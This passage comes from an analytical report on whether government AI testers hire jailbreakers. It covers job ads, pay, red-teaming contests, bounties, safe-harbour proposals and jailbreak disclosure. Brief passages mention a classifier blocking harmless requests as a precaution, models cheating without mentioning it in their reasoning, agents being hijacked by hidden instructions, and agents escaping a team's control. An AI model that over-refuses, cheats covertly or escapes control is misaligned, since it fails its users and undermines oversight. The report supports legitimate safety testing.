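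None of this requires experience at an AI company. People in many fields learn to use control groups and hold back data, and professional testers are still working out how to apply these methods to AI. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". An experienced jailbreaker who took up capability testing now would therefore have less to catch up on than in a field with established methods.

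There is little direct evidence that jailbreakers can move from elicitation to measurement. In the bug bounty and the Arena, they supplied attacks and others did the measuring. Alexandra Souly has done both, but she came to the work through university research, so her career doesn't show how a self-taught hobbyist would manage. One of the early jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed did score models in a spreadsheet, which is at least a useful habit for measurement.

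## Whether government testers recruit from these communities

A government can employ a jailbreaker who has learned to measure as well as attack, sign a contract with her or her company, run a contest that she enters, or offer a bounty for a particular piece of work. Employment would give her the most influence, because she could test models before release and help decide what to try next. Someone who enters a contest may never learn what the government did with her attacks, so official support for a contest doesn't show that a government hires jailbreakers. Most of the public evidence on these routes comes from Britain and the United States.

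### Jobs at UK AISI

UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 30 September 2026, shows most clearly what the British government wants in a red-teamer. The misuse team, which attacks the safeguards of frontier models, wanted research scientists to choose the questions and design the experiments, and research engineers to build the software.

UK AISI asked applicants for expertise in attacking and protecting systems based on language models, or broader experience of research on frontier models, but not for experience at an AI company. The signs of a good fit included hands-on research with language models (such as training, fine-tuning or evaluation), well-documented code, and a "track record of peer-reviewed publications in top-tier ML conferences or journals". UK AISI listed red-teaming experience, on any kind of system, lower down among the extras that strong candidates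 might have.

The institute gave these items as examples and didn't expect one person to have them all, so a publication record wasn't required. But it also said an ideal candidate would have a strong record of publishing new research. An applicant with no papers would have to make up for that with something else, and it isn't clear what would be enough.

Academic red-teamers fit these criteria well because they already write papers about attacks on language models. The best fine-tuners could also fit them well. Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, two of the Reddit users behind the context-window work, had trained models, released code and published a paper at a leading conference. A hobbyist who had only written prompts could meet the red-teaming criterion but few others.

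The work itself partly explains the preference for researchers, since writing jailbreaks by hand is probably a small part of the job. The sample projects include building software that attacks safeguards automatically, designing a benchmark for spotting misuse across many conversations, and studying poisoned training data. In the anthrax test that The Star described, the red team's algorithm sent the chatbot thousands of questions and prompts.

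UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* for the wider Red Team sets no specific experience requirements. It invites engineers and scientists at every level to send a CV if no current vacancy suits them, but the institute will contact them only if a suitable role comes up.

A contest player without publications would have had a better chance with the team that measures hacking ability. UK AISI's job listing *Cyber Security researcher* is undated, but it uses the name the institute adopted in February 2025. Applicants needed experience in at least one of four areas, including cybersecurity red-teaming, for which the institute counted bug bounties, penetration testing and capture-the-flag contests. The people who played against AI agents in Palisade's two contests therefore already had relevant experience.

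This job is also closer to capability testing, since the researcher would design hacking challenges for AI agents and advise colleagues on how to interpret the results. But UK AISI was looking for hacking expertise rather than skill at getting the best out of a model, so a good hacker would still have to learn elicitation or work with someone who knew it. The researcher would also have to commit to at least four days a week for two years and spend part of each week in London, which rules out most hobbyists.

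#### Pay and vetting

Most offers for the misuse team fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus an employer pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary. The institute can pay this much because it adds a technical allowance to the normal civil service salary. At the top level, the allowance is £70,395 and the base salary £74,605.

This is still far below what AI companies pay. The Star's article, first published in the *New York Times* in May 2026, reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. A lab researcher therefore needs a strong reason to join, while a PhD student or self-taught fine-tuner might get a pay rise. This gives the institute a practical reason to recruit outside the labs, whatever it thinks of lab training.

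Successful applicants to UK AISI must pass a criminal record check and get the government's baseline security clearance. The institute also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some roles require more vetting. An anonymous jailbreaker would have to give the institute their real name, but wouldn't necessarily have to make it public. The institute may be able to hire people of any nationality, which matters for a community that meets online.

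#### Where the staff came from

The Star reports that the institute has roughly 100 staff, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, with experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs". Neither source gives a breakdown, so the share who have worked at a frontier developer is unclear.

Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

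UK AISI is therefore evidence that a team can give important technical jobs to people from outside the labs, but not that frontier testing can be done without lab-trained people. Xander Davies, who leads the misuse team with Eric Winsor, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The team's members also work with former Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind staff elsewhere in the institute, so an outsider could pick up a lab's habits without ever working at one.

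### Jobs at the American institute

CAISI's stated requirements were more open to self-taught applicants than UK AISI's. In early 2026, CAISI advertised posts on its Agent Security team whose duties included hands-on red-teaming and assessing the risk of jailbreaks. Applicants needed at least a year of specialised experience in building software that trains, runs or evaluates AI models, in researching deep learning or attacks against machine learning, or in finding and fixing security weaknesses, especially in AI systems.

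For this post, CAISI didn't ask for publications or employment at an AI company. Unpaid experience counted, and education could not qualify anyone. CAISI also limited résumés to two pages, so LawAI's warning that government hiring filters favour advanced degrees and long résumés hardly applies here.

A self-taught jailbreaker could have argued that a year of breaking models was a year of finding security weaknesses. She would still have had to show that her experience was equivalent to at least GS-12, a fairly senior federal pay grade. To get credit for it, she would have had to list the dates and hours worked. Someone who jailbreaks occasionally and keeps no records would find that difficult.

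For a senior post on offensive hacking, CAISI wanted someone who could relate tests of AI models to the methods of real adversaries, according to its summary of the duties. A job-board copy of the advertisement lists a current TS/SCI clearance as a requirement. This clearance gives access to some of the most sensitive American intelligence, and few hobbyists or academics hold one. For a contest player, the cyber post was therefore easier to get than the red-team post in Britain but much harder in the United States.

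Top pay was similar in the US and Britain. NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), an advertisement for a related CAISI post, offered $121,785 to $197,200. UK AISI's maximum was £145,000, which The Star converts to about $195,000.

All of these American jobs require US citizenship. The Melbourne lawyer who came first in the original Arena could apply to UK AISI but probably not to CAISI.

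CAISI's openness to outsiders soon mattered less because it stopped hiring. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On its careers page, updated on 30 September 2026, CAISSI describes six teams, including those for agent security, cyber and frontier assessment, and says none of them is hiring. One team still takes part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies.

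The centre is also small and unsettled. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that staff have left and that it has no permanent leader. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. If the centre isn't recruiting jailbreakers, that may be because it isn't hiring at all.

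### Contests, and one with job interviews as a prize

The White House backed a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. According to Foreign Policy's *Inside the White House-Backed Effort to Hack AI* (2023), people queued for 50-minute turns at 156 computers and tried to make models from eight companies misbehave, for instance by getting them to claim to be human or get sums wrong. The event had 2,200 sessions in two and a half days.

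The winner completed 21 challenges for 510 points, an average of about 24 each. Challenges were worth between 20 and 50 points, so most of those completed must have been near the easy end. An hour or so at a conference computer could not show much about anyone's limits.

The organisers weren't looking for recruits. Rumman Chowdhury, who coordinated the event, told TRT World beforehand that they needed thousands of people with a wide range of experience, and called the event "a direct pipeline to give feedback to companies". The idea had grown out of a workshop where community college students hacked a model. The American testing institute could not have hired anyone who stood out, because it did not exist yet.

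UK AISI went much further in the Arena contest of March and April 2025. It was the main sponsor of the $171,800 prize fund, to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed. On the contest's rules page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, Gray Swan promised the ten people with the most successful attacks fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. Gray Swan (2025) later confirmed that the top ten had won these interviews.

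This is the strongest evidence that a government tester has tried to recruit from the jailbreaking community. The ten places depended only on results, so contestants didn't need a degree, a publication or a job in technology. An interview doesn't guarantee a job, though, and fast-tracked candidates would presumably still face something similar to UK AISI's usual process for the misuse team, which includes a research interview and a technical assessment.

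#### How well the contest identified talent

The contest was good at separating exceptional jailbreakers from the rest. Each of the top ten had between 835 and 924 successes, counting repeated successes against the same model in the same scenario only once. The average participant had about 31. The top ten were about one in 200 of the participants but had 8,955 successes together, about one in seven of the total. Luck can't explain a gap this large, but hours of work may explain part of it, because the contest lasted a month and some prizes grew with every success.

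The top five all scored 924. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum would have been 968, but two of the models joined late, so 924 was probably the highest possible score. Gray Swan ranked the five by speed. The contest had therefore become too easy for an employer to tell which of them was best.

The rules also made the contest less like the job by requiring contestants to write every attack by hand, while the misuse team spends much of its time building automated attack tools. The requirement was sensible for a contest because it tied the results to each person's own skill. But an interviewer would learn that a winner could break models, but not whether she could write the software or design an experiment.

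#### What became of the winners

At least one of the five got a job through these communities, though not with a government. The contestant known as Clovis Mint, who finished fourth and won $9,262 in total, is now a red-team engineer at Gray Swan and also works in application security at Blizzard. He is probably the Blizzard engineer whom Forbes interviewed.

Another contestant seems to have moved into research. In *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*, Croft describes competing from Puerto Rico in Gray Swan's 2024 contest. An Ayla Croft also co-wrote *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper about the 2025 contest, with Davies and Robert Kirk of UK AISI. If they are the same person, she went from attacking models for prizes to publishing with government testers in little more than a year.

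Gray Swan also says in an announcement that its training challenges teach the skills its sponsors "look for when hiring or contracting red-teamers". UK AISI has been a sponsor, but so have several AI companies, and Gray Swan has an obvious reason to advertise job prospects to new members. The claim would be stronger evidence if Gray Swan said which sponsors had hired whom.

#### Getting the attacks without the attackers

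CAISI helped analyze a later Gray Swan contest and will receive data from it, including the participants' attack strategies, which it plans to use in its own tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and that they succeeded at least once against every model.

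CAISI can therefore use jailbreakers' skill without employing them. This works best for attacks that remain useful after the contest. CAISI reports that some families of attack also worked on other models and in other scenarios, much as they had in the earlier Arena contest. But the attacks in a dataset are fixed, so an institute that has only the data still needs someone on its staff who can invent new ones when a company changes its safeguards.

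#### The precedent in cybersecurity

Government agencies were using contests to find hackers well before they had AI models to test. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) notes that the US National Security Agency, like Google and Facebook, organises capture-the-flag contests to identify and recruit security talent. Employers also use such contests to screen applicants, much as software companies use coding interviews.

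The researchers studied picoCTF 2019, a two-week contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. Of 46,052 registered teams, 18,201 solved at least one challenge, and only 13 solved all 124. As in the Arena, teams that solved everything were ranked by speed. The hardest challenges required professional tools and deep technical knowledge.

Jailbreaking contests resemble hacking contests closely enough that the same approach to recruitment could work. The contest matches the job better in hacking, though, because taking a program apart to find a flag is much the same work a security analyst does, while talking an agent into breaking its rules is only one part of an official tester's work. Cuevas and colleagues also didn't examine whether people recruited through contests do well in their jobs, so the precedent shows only that agencies find contests worth running.

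Interviews with the top five teams suggest that contests can also show government testers how to build a team. The best teams divided the challenges among specialists, some of whom had never worked together before. A government tester could likewise team a contest winner with a statistician and a software engineer, instead of looking for one person with all three skills.

### Contracts and bounties

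In November 2024, UK AISI was running a bounty that came close to buying elicitation skill directly. It offered to pay individuals and organisations for new tests of dangerous abilities in autonomous agents and for harnesses that made agents perform better. It wanted the harnesses for capability elicitation, and the bounty did not cover jailbreaking.

UK AISI's bounty had two stages. Applicants first submitted a design for staff to review. Those whose test designs were accepted received £2,000 for computing and then built the test. UK AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 for each hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test, and set separate terms for harnesses.

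These rates are far higher than the $15 an hour that the start-up behind CAI would have earned for its 500 hours of work if it had won Palisade's whole prize fund. At UK AISI's rates, those 500 hours would cost £50,000 to £100,000, and James Lucassen's 17 hours on Imperturbable would cost £1,700 to £3,400.

Reviewing designs first also avoids duplicated work, which is common in bounties. Cuevas and colleagues report that 30 to 40% of submissions to bug bounty programmes are duplicates, and only the first person to report a fault gets paid. UK AISI could turn down a repeated idea before the applicant had spent weeks on it, and it offered to put applicants with similar ideas in touch with each other.

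Outsiders did have to meet professional standards. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) sets out the minimum requirements for tests, the first being that they are built in Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software. Someone who could only write prompts would have struggled, but anyone could download Inspect and practise, and the institute held two online question sessions for applicants. *Getting started with model evaluations* (2024), a blog post by someone then taking an introductory course in AI safety, describes using the bounty's criteria as a source of ideas.

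Interest was higher than UK AISI had expected, and the institute extended the deadline for designs by two weeks, to 14 December. Finished work was due by 15 March 2025. The institute doesn't seem to have published the outcome, so it is unclear how many harnesses it bought, if any, or whether the sellers had ever worked at a lab. The high interest shows that people wanted to do the work, but judging how well they did it would require the results.

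#### Unpaid contributions

Outsiders can also contribute informally through Inspect. Anyone can submit work to *Inspect Evals*, a public collection of tests that UK AISI created with two other organisations. According to the project's page on the fundraising site Manifund, UK AISI, CAISI and METR all use the collection, and people use it in elicitation experiments such as developing harnesses. This claim deserves some caution because the project was describing its own value to possible funders.

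DEF CON has made the same software, Inspect, familiar to jailbreakers. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a later contest there in which contestants could report flaws through a web page, the easiest way to take part, or through Inspect, whose automatic testing gave its users a large advantage. Contestants who used Inspect were practising with a government tester's own tools, which is better preparation for official work than typing prompts into a chat window.

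#### Working through organisations

Contracts are harder to trace than contests because governments often sign them with organisations rather than individuals. UK AISI's cyber researchers may coordinate teams of internal and external experts who explore a model's capabilities without following a fixed set of tasks. This work would suit a skilled independent practitioner, but the institute doesn't say who the external experts are. Its misuse team may also collaborate with Gray Swan, in which case the institute could benefit from contest winners employed by Gray Swan without recruiting them.

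In December 2025, CAISI invited AI experts to express interest in working with it through federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations with nonprofits. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* links the call to the 17 tasks the Trump administration gave the centre. ExecutiveGov reports elsewhere that the possible projects included testing systems for jailbreaks. A guest researcher could in principle be an independent practitioner, but the only agreement NIST has announced with an outside research partner of this kind is with a nonprofit organisation, OpenMined.

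ARIA, another British public body, funds research but doesn't test models for the government. It has invited proposals for an open arena for AI agents. ARIA wants teams of widely varying skill to be able to enter from anywhere in the world, and it wants to score the agents on both how well they do their tasks and how secure they are. Such a contest could reveal people who are good at getting a model to perform well, whom a jailbreaking contest would miss.

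### Why silence about hires proves little

No public report seems to name anyone whom UK AISI hired because of the Arena contest, or any self-taught jailbreaker on the staff of a government tester. There may still be some. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, lists dozens of contributors by name but doesn't mention where any of them worked before. Most of the Arena's top ten competed under invented names, so readers couldn't tell if one of them appeared on such a list.

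Even if the contest had worked as intended, it would also have led to few hires. If half of the ten winners had taken up the interview and the institute had hired one in five of them, it would have gained one employee. If such a hire had a 30% chance of becoming public, there would probably be no public record of it.

The same uncertainty applies to contractors, who may have signed confidentiality agreements, and to the winners of the 2024 bounty. The public record does show that UK AISI offered interviews based on contest results and money for outsiders' harnesses, and that CAISI wrote at least one job description whose requirements a self-taught applicant could have met. UK AISI could remove much of the doubt without naming anyone by publishing how many of the ten accepted an interview, how many it hired, and how many harnesses it bought.

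## Model access, legal protection and payment by AI companies

A jailbreaker who joins a government institute gets a salary and better access to models. In 2025, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI access to models, documentation, details of their safeguards and tools that the public can't use. A jailbreaker working alone would have only the public version of a closed model, and could use it only as much as she could afford.

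### What an outsider can't get

| What she lacks | What this does to a capability result |
|---|---|
| Models before release | The result comes too late to affect the decision to release |
| A helpful-only version | Refusals lower the score, or the jailbreak that avoids them does |
| Permission to fine-tune | She may miss ability that prompts don't bring out |
| The model's full reasoning | She may misread why it failed, or miss cheating |
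| Money for computing | She makes too few attempts to see rare successes |

Helpful-only versions matter more as companies filter more requests. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists hacking, penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties among the activities its classifiers should block until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. It also blocks many harmless requests as a precaution. A tester who gave the public version a set of hacking challenges could easily measure the filters instead of the model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, add that outsiders often can't tell whether a filter caught the request, the model declined it, or the interface cut off the answer. They also want access to a version that stays the same, because testers can't repeat an experiment on a model the company has changed or withdrawn.

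Companies guard their models' reasoning closely. OpenAI (2026) treats it as a flaw when a model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning, and accepts reports of such leaks through its public Safety Bug Bounty. A tester who sees only a wrong answer has little to help her tell whether the model misunderstood the task or deliberately underperformed. Even the full reasoning would not always settle the question, since UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

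A tester with a small budget may never see a model succeed at a task it can sometimes do. If each attempt at a long hacking task costs $20 and the model succeeds 2% of the time, a tester with $500 can make 25 attempts and has a 60% chance of seeing no success. With $5,000, that chance falls below 1%. Real costs can be similar. One run of Johan Land's system on ARC Prize's 120 unpublished puzzles costs about $4,700, at $38.99 per puzzle.

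Most of these gaps in access make a model look weaker than it is. Hidden reasoning is the exception, because a tester who can't see the reasoning may miss cheating and report too high a score. Poor access therefore mainly weakens an outsider's claims about what a model can't do.

Companies give some outsiders extra access. In an earlier bounty, Anthropic let researchers attack classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly. The current terms, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), give accepted participants free use of Anthropic's most advanced public model with the classifiers running. Free use removes the cost for people testing safeguards, but it doesn't help with capability tests, which need the safeguards off.

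### Terms of service and account bans

A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models. Its terms of service make that policy part of a contract, so the company can sue anyone who breaks it or close their account. Longpre and colleagues, including PAIR co-creator Alexander Robey, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking even for research.

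"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It omits most details to protect the researchers, which makes the claim hard to check. In one case it describes, an artist reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. A suspension without a refund can cost hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult if the company also blocks the person's credit card and email address.

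Enforcement was uneven. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and much of the research they knew of used its models. Much of the rest used Meta's Llama models, which people can attack on their own computers without risking an account. The group also says that fear of reprisals can push researchers towards milder attacks. If so, published research gives the least coverage to the most dangerous requests, which are official testers' main concern. The evidence for this effect comes from informal conversations among the group and their colleagues, which left out anyone the terms had deterred completely.

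Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts getting round technical protections on copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues point to cases against security researchers, and to OpenAI's argument that the *New York Times* had in effect hacked its model to gather evidence for a lawsuit. Neither example involves a hobbyist jailbreaking a chatbot. A hobbyist seems much more likely to be banned than sued, though a ban may end the work of someone who depends on one company's model.

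### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. The researcher must test only the permitted systems, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under the second, a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise such researchers' accounts and would restore any it penalised by mistake.

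One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, so someone who used a jailbreak to cause harm would lose it. This rule works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for decisions about blocking accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user before it knows what she will do with the answers.

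To get round this, they suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, or that companies offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vetting would suit academic red-teamers, but a university has little reason to vouch for an anonymous jailbreaker on Discord, who would probably benefit more from a fair appeal. Neither arrangement would protect the jailbreaker from criminal charges, which a company can't waive.

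OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research, although the scope remained unclear. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for traditional security research, but each kept the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer offering comprehensive protection.

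In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. According to its documentation, a company that adopts such a statement authorises good-faith research and protects researchers from legal action by the company itself. CyberScoop traces the idea to the US Justice Department, which had announced four years earlier that it would stop seeking charges over good-faith security research. HackerOne can't make developers adopt its wording, so researchers still have to check the terms of each company whose model they attack.

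### Where to report a jailbreak

In software security, someone who finds a flaw tells the company, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a similar process for AI that would also cover flaws other than security holes. Researchers including Ghosh and Longpre later tested ideas about reporting with hundreds of red-teamers at DEF CON and set out best practices for outside reports.

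*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, in July. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and reporting it to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. With FLARE-AI, a person fills in one form with six required fields and chooses who receives it. The system is still a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University reports that CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated software repairs since 1988, plans to integrate FLARE-AI into its disclosure process.

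*From bugs to bypasses*, a post on disclosure that the UK AI Security Institute worked on with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers programmes that pay for ways round safeguards and programmes that only receive reports. Professional Security says the post's suggested principles draw on the institute's experience of judging the Arena contest. The two organisations thought the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had just launched could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The principles are advice, so they don't protect a researcher whose account a company closes.

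According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks as of August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

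OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. It accepts attacks that use hidden instructions to hijack an agent, but only if they work at least half the time. This is much stricter than most contests, where a single success can count, so someone used to contests would have to learn to measure reliability.

Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than biological ones. Its channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but requires no non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak. They may be right, but the fields also differ in that a software company can fix a weakness that a model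 has exposed, and there is no comparable fix once instructions for making a pathogen are published.

Along with the channel, Anthropic published a draft scale for how serious a cyber jailbreak is. The score depends on how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak scores lower if an expert has to pick out the few answers that work, so researchers have a reason to check the quality of the answers. But a jailbreak scores zero for ease of discovery if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher has kept it secret. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but basing prizes on it would penalise the most skilled and discreet researchers.

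### How the paid programmes compare with an early blueprint

Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *AI Safety Bounties* treats three choices as most important in designing a bounty: what earns a prize, who runs the programme and how much access participants get. Its preferred design differs in almost every respect from the biology programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic now run.

| Choice | Rethink Priorities' preferred design | OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes |
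|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An independent organisation or government | The developer |
| What earns a prize | A dangerous ability beyond what earlier testers found | A jailbreak that works across the company's biology questions |
| Who can take part | Anyone | Applicants the company accepts |
| Access | Public models | Anthropic gives free access; OpenAI requires an existing ChatGPT account |
| Top reward | Up to $1 million | $50,000 at OpenAI, $35,000 at Anthropic |
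| Publication | By default, if judged safe | Only with the company's consent |

Rethink Priorities' preferred design would pay outsiders to elicit capabilities, while the existing programmes pay them to get past safeguards. Someone who built a harness that made a model far better at hacking, without breaking any rules, would earn nothing from either company's biology bounty. UK AISI's 2024 bounty for harnesses was closer to that design.

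In 2022, OpenAI offered 20 prizes of $500 in API credits for feedback on ChatGPT. The contest attracted 1,500 entries, but one researcher told Rethink Priorities that none had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design and wanted future entrants to submit several examples of the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its top prize from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a temporary bounty into a continuing private programme (OpenAI, 2026).

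Rethink Priorities also estimates that bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 in prizes. The 2025 Arena contest had almost 2,000 participants and $171,800 in prizes, or one participant for every $86. The estimate was somewhat optimistic for AI, but it suggests that a public body could attract many participants for less than a few salaries.

A bounty for dangerous abilities would carry risks that a jailbreaking contest mostly avoids. Rethink Priorities worried that participants might test a model on real people or systems, for example by sending actual phishing emails, and recommended reviewing the danger every year. UK AISI's accident in July 2026, in which a professional team lost control of some of its agents, makes this worry more serious. An organiser could reduce the risk by requiring participants to work in a secure environment. Kahn reports that Gray Swan builds simulated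 environments, has outsiders help check whether anyone can escape from them, and monitors what the agents do.

### What participants may say

Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may tell people that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to describe any jailbreak they submit, even one the company has fixed. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. The NDA for OpenAI's programme covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to the company's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*.

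These terms make it hard for a jailbreaker to prove her skill to others. UK AISI's misuse team wanted research publications, but someone who had found three universal jailbreaks through Anthropic's programme could list only her participation on a CV. The public also learns less about how robust the models are. Rethink Priorities had warned that a private bounty could attract discoveries that people would otherwise have posted online.

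Some secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone build one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let companies keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or an agreed delay has passed. They also want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other developers whose models have the same weakness. Current NDAs leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company.

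Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to companies grading the submissions. Anthropic decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" how much a jailbreak is worth, and a company that admits to a serious one may damage its own reputation. The two want public grading rules and appeals to an independent expert, with an outside body eventually taking over the grading. Gleave has a stake in this because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and others. But he also knows from that work that developers dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for fixes.

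### How independent the independents are

Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for the latest Gray Swan Arena contest. Gray Swan also runs private contests for the labs, and participants have to sign NDAs. A successful contestant may therefore get her income, her access to models without safeguards and her permission to publish from the companies whose models she is testing, even though she doesn't work for any of them.

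Gray Swan itself has closer ties to the labs. Forbes reports that the leading labs provide most of its revenue, and that OpenAI became its first customer less than a month after it started. This gives Gray Swan a commercial reason to keep OpenAI satisfied. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs the safety committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board and oversees major releases in that role, so he could have to judge a release partly on tests that OpenAI bought from his own company.

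There is no public evidence that this has changed a test result or a release decision. OpenAI also benefits from having someone with Kolter's understanding of attacks on the committee. Requiring him to step aside whenever Gray Swan's work is at issue would address the most direct conflict of interest, but the committee would lose his expertise on the decisions where it may be most useful.

The conflict of interest is smaller for ordinary contestants. They earn money by breaking a model, so they have no reason to go easy on it, whoever provides the prize. Gleave similarly told Rethink Priorities in 2023 that avoiding bad incentives was one of the largest benefits of bounties. A consultant on a renewable contract has more reason to please the customer. But a sponsor could still influence the results through the choice of scenarios, the definition of success or what Gray Swan publishes, none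 of which contestants control.

Having several rival sponsors makes that harder. If the four companies had contributed equally, the fund would still have held $225,000 after any one of them withdrew. A sponsor might also object if the organiser favoured one of its competitors. But the rivals share some interests. None of them would welcome a contest that led governments to restrict the whole industry, and Gray Swan would find it very hard to replace most of its customers at once.

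Public leaderboards give contestants a reputation that no company can take away by cancelling a contract. This works even for people who compete under pseudonyms, as long as they can later prove who they are. But a leaderboard doesn't show whether the organiser chose easy scenarios, and a private contest gives participants no public record.

Public money could reduce the dependence further. UK AISI was the main sponsor of the 2025 contest, but all four sponsors named for the October 2026 contest are companies. Jailbreakers can also sell to independent buyers such as 0DIN, a bounty programme that tests models from more than one developer. 0DIN claims it had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 before the one that made headlines, although it has a commercial reason to advertise this.

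Only the developer can give outsiders access to a closed model before release, or to a version that doesn't refuse requests, and none of this money buys that access. Outsiders are much freer with open-weight models, but Longpre and colleagues found that Meta had reserved the right to withdraw permission to use Llama 2.
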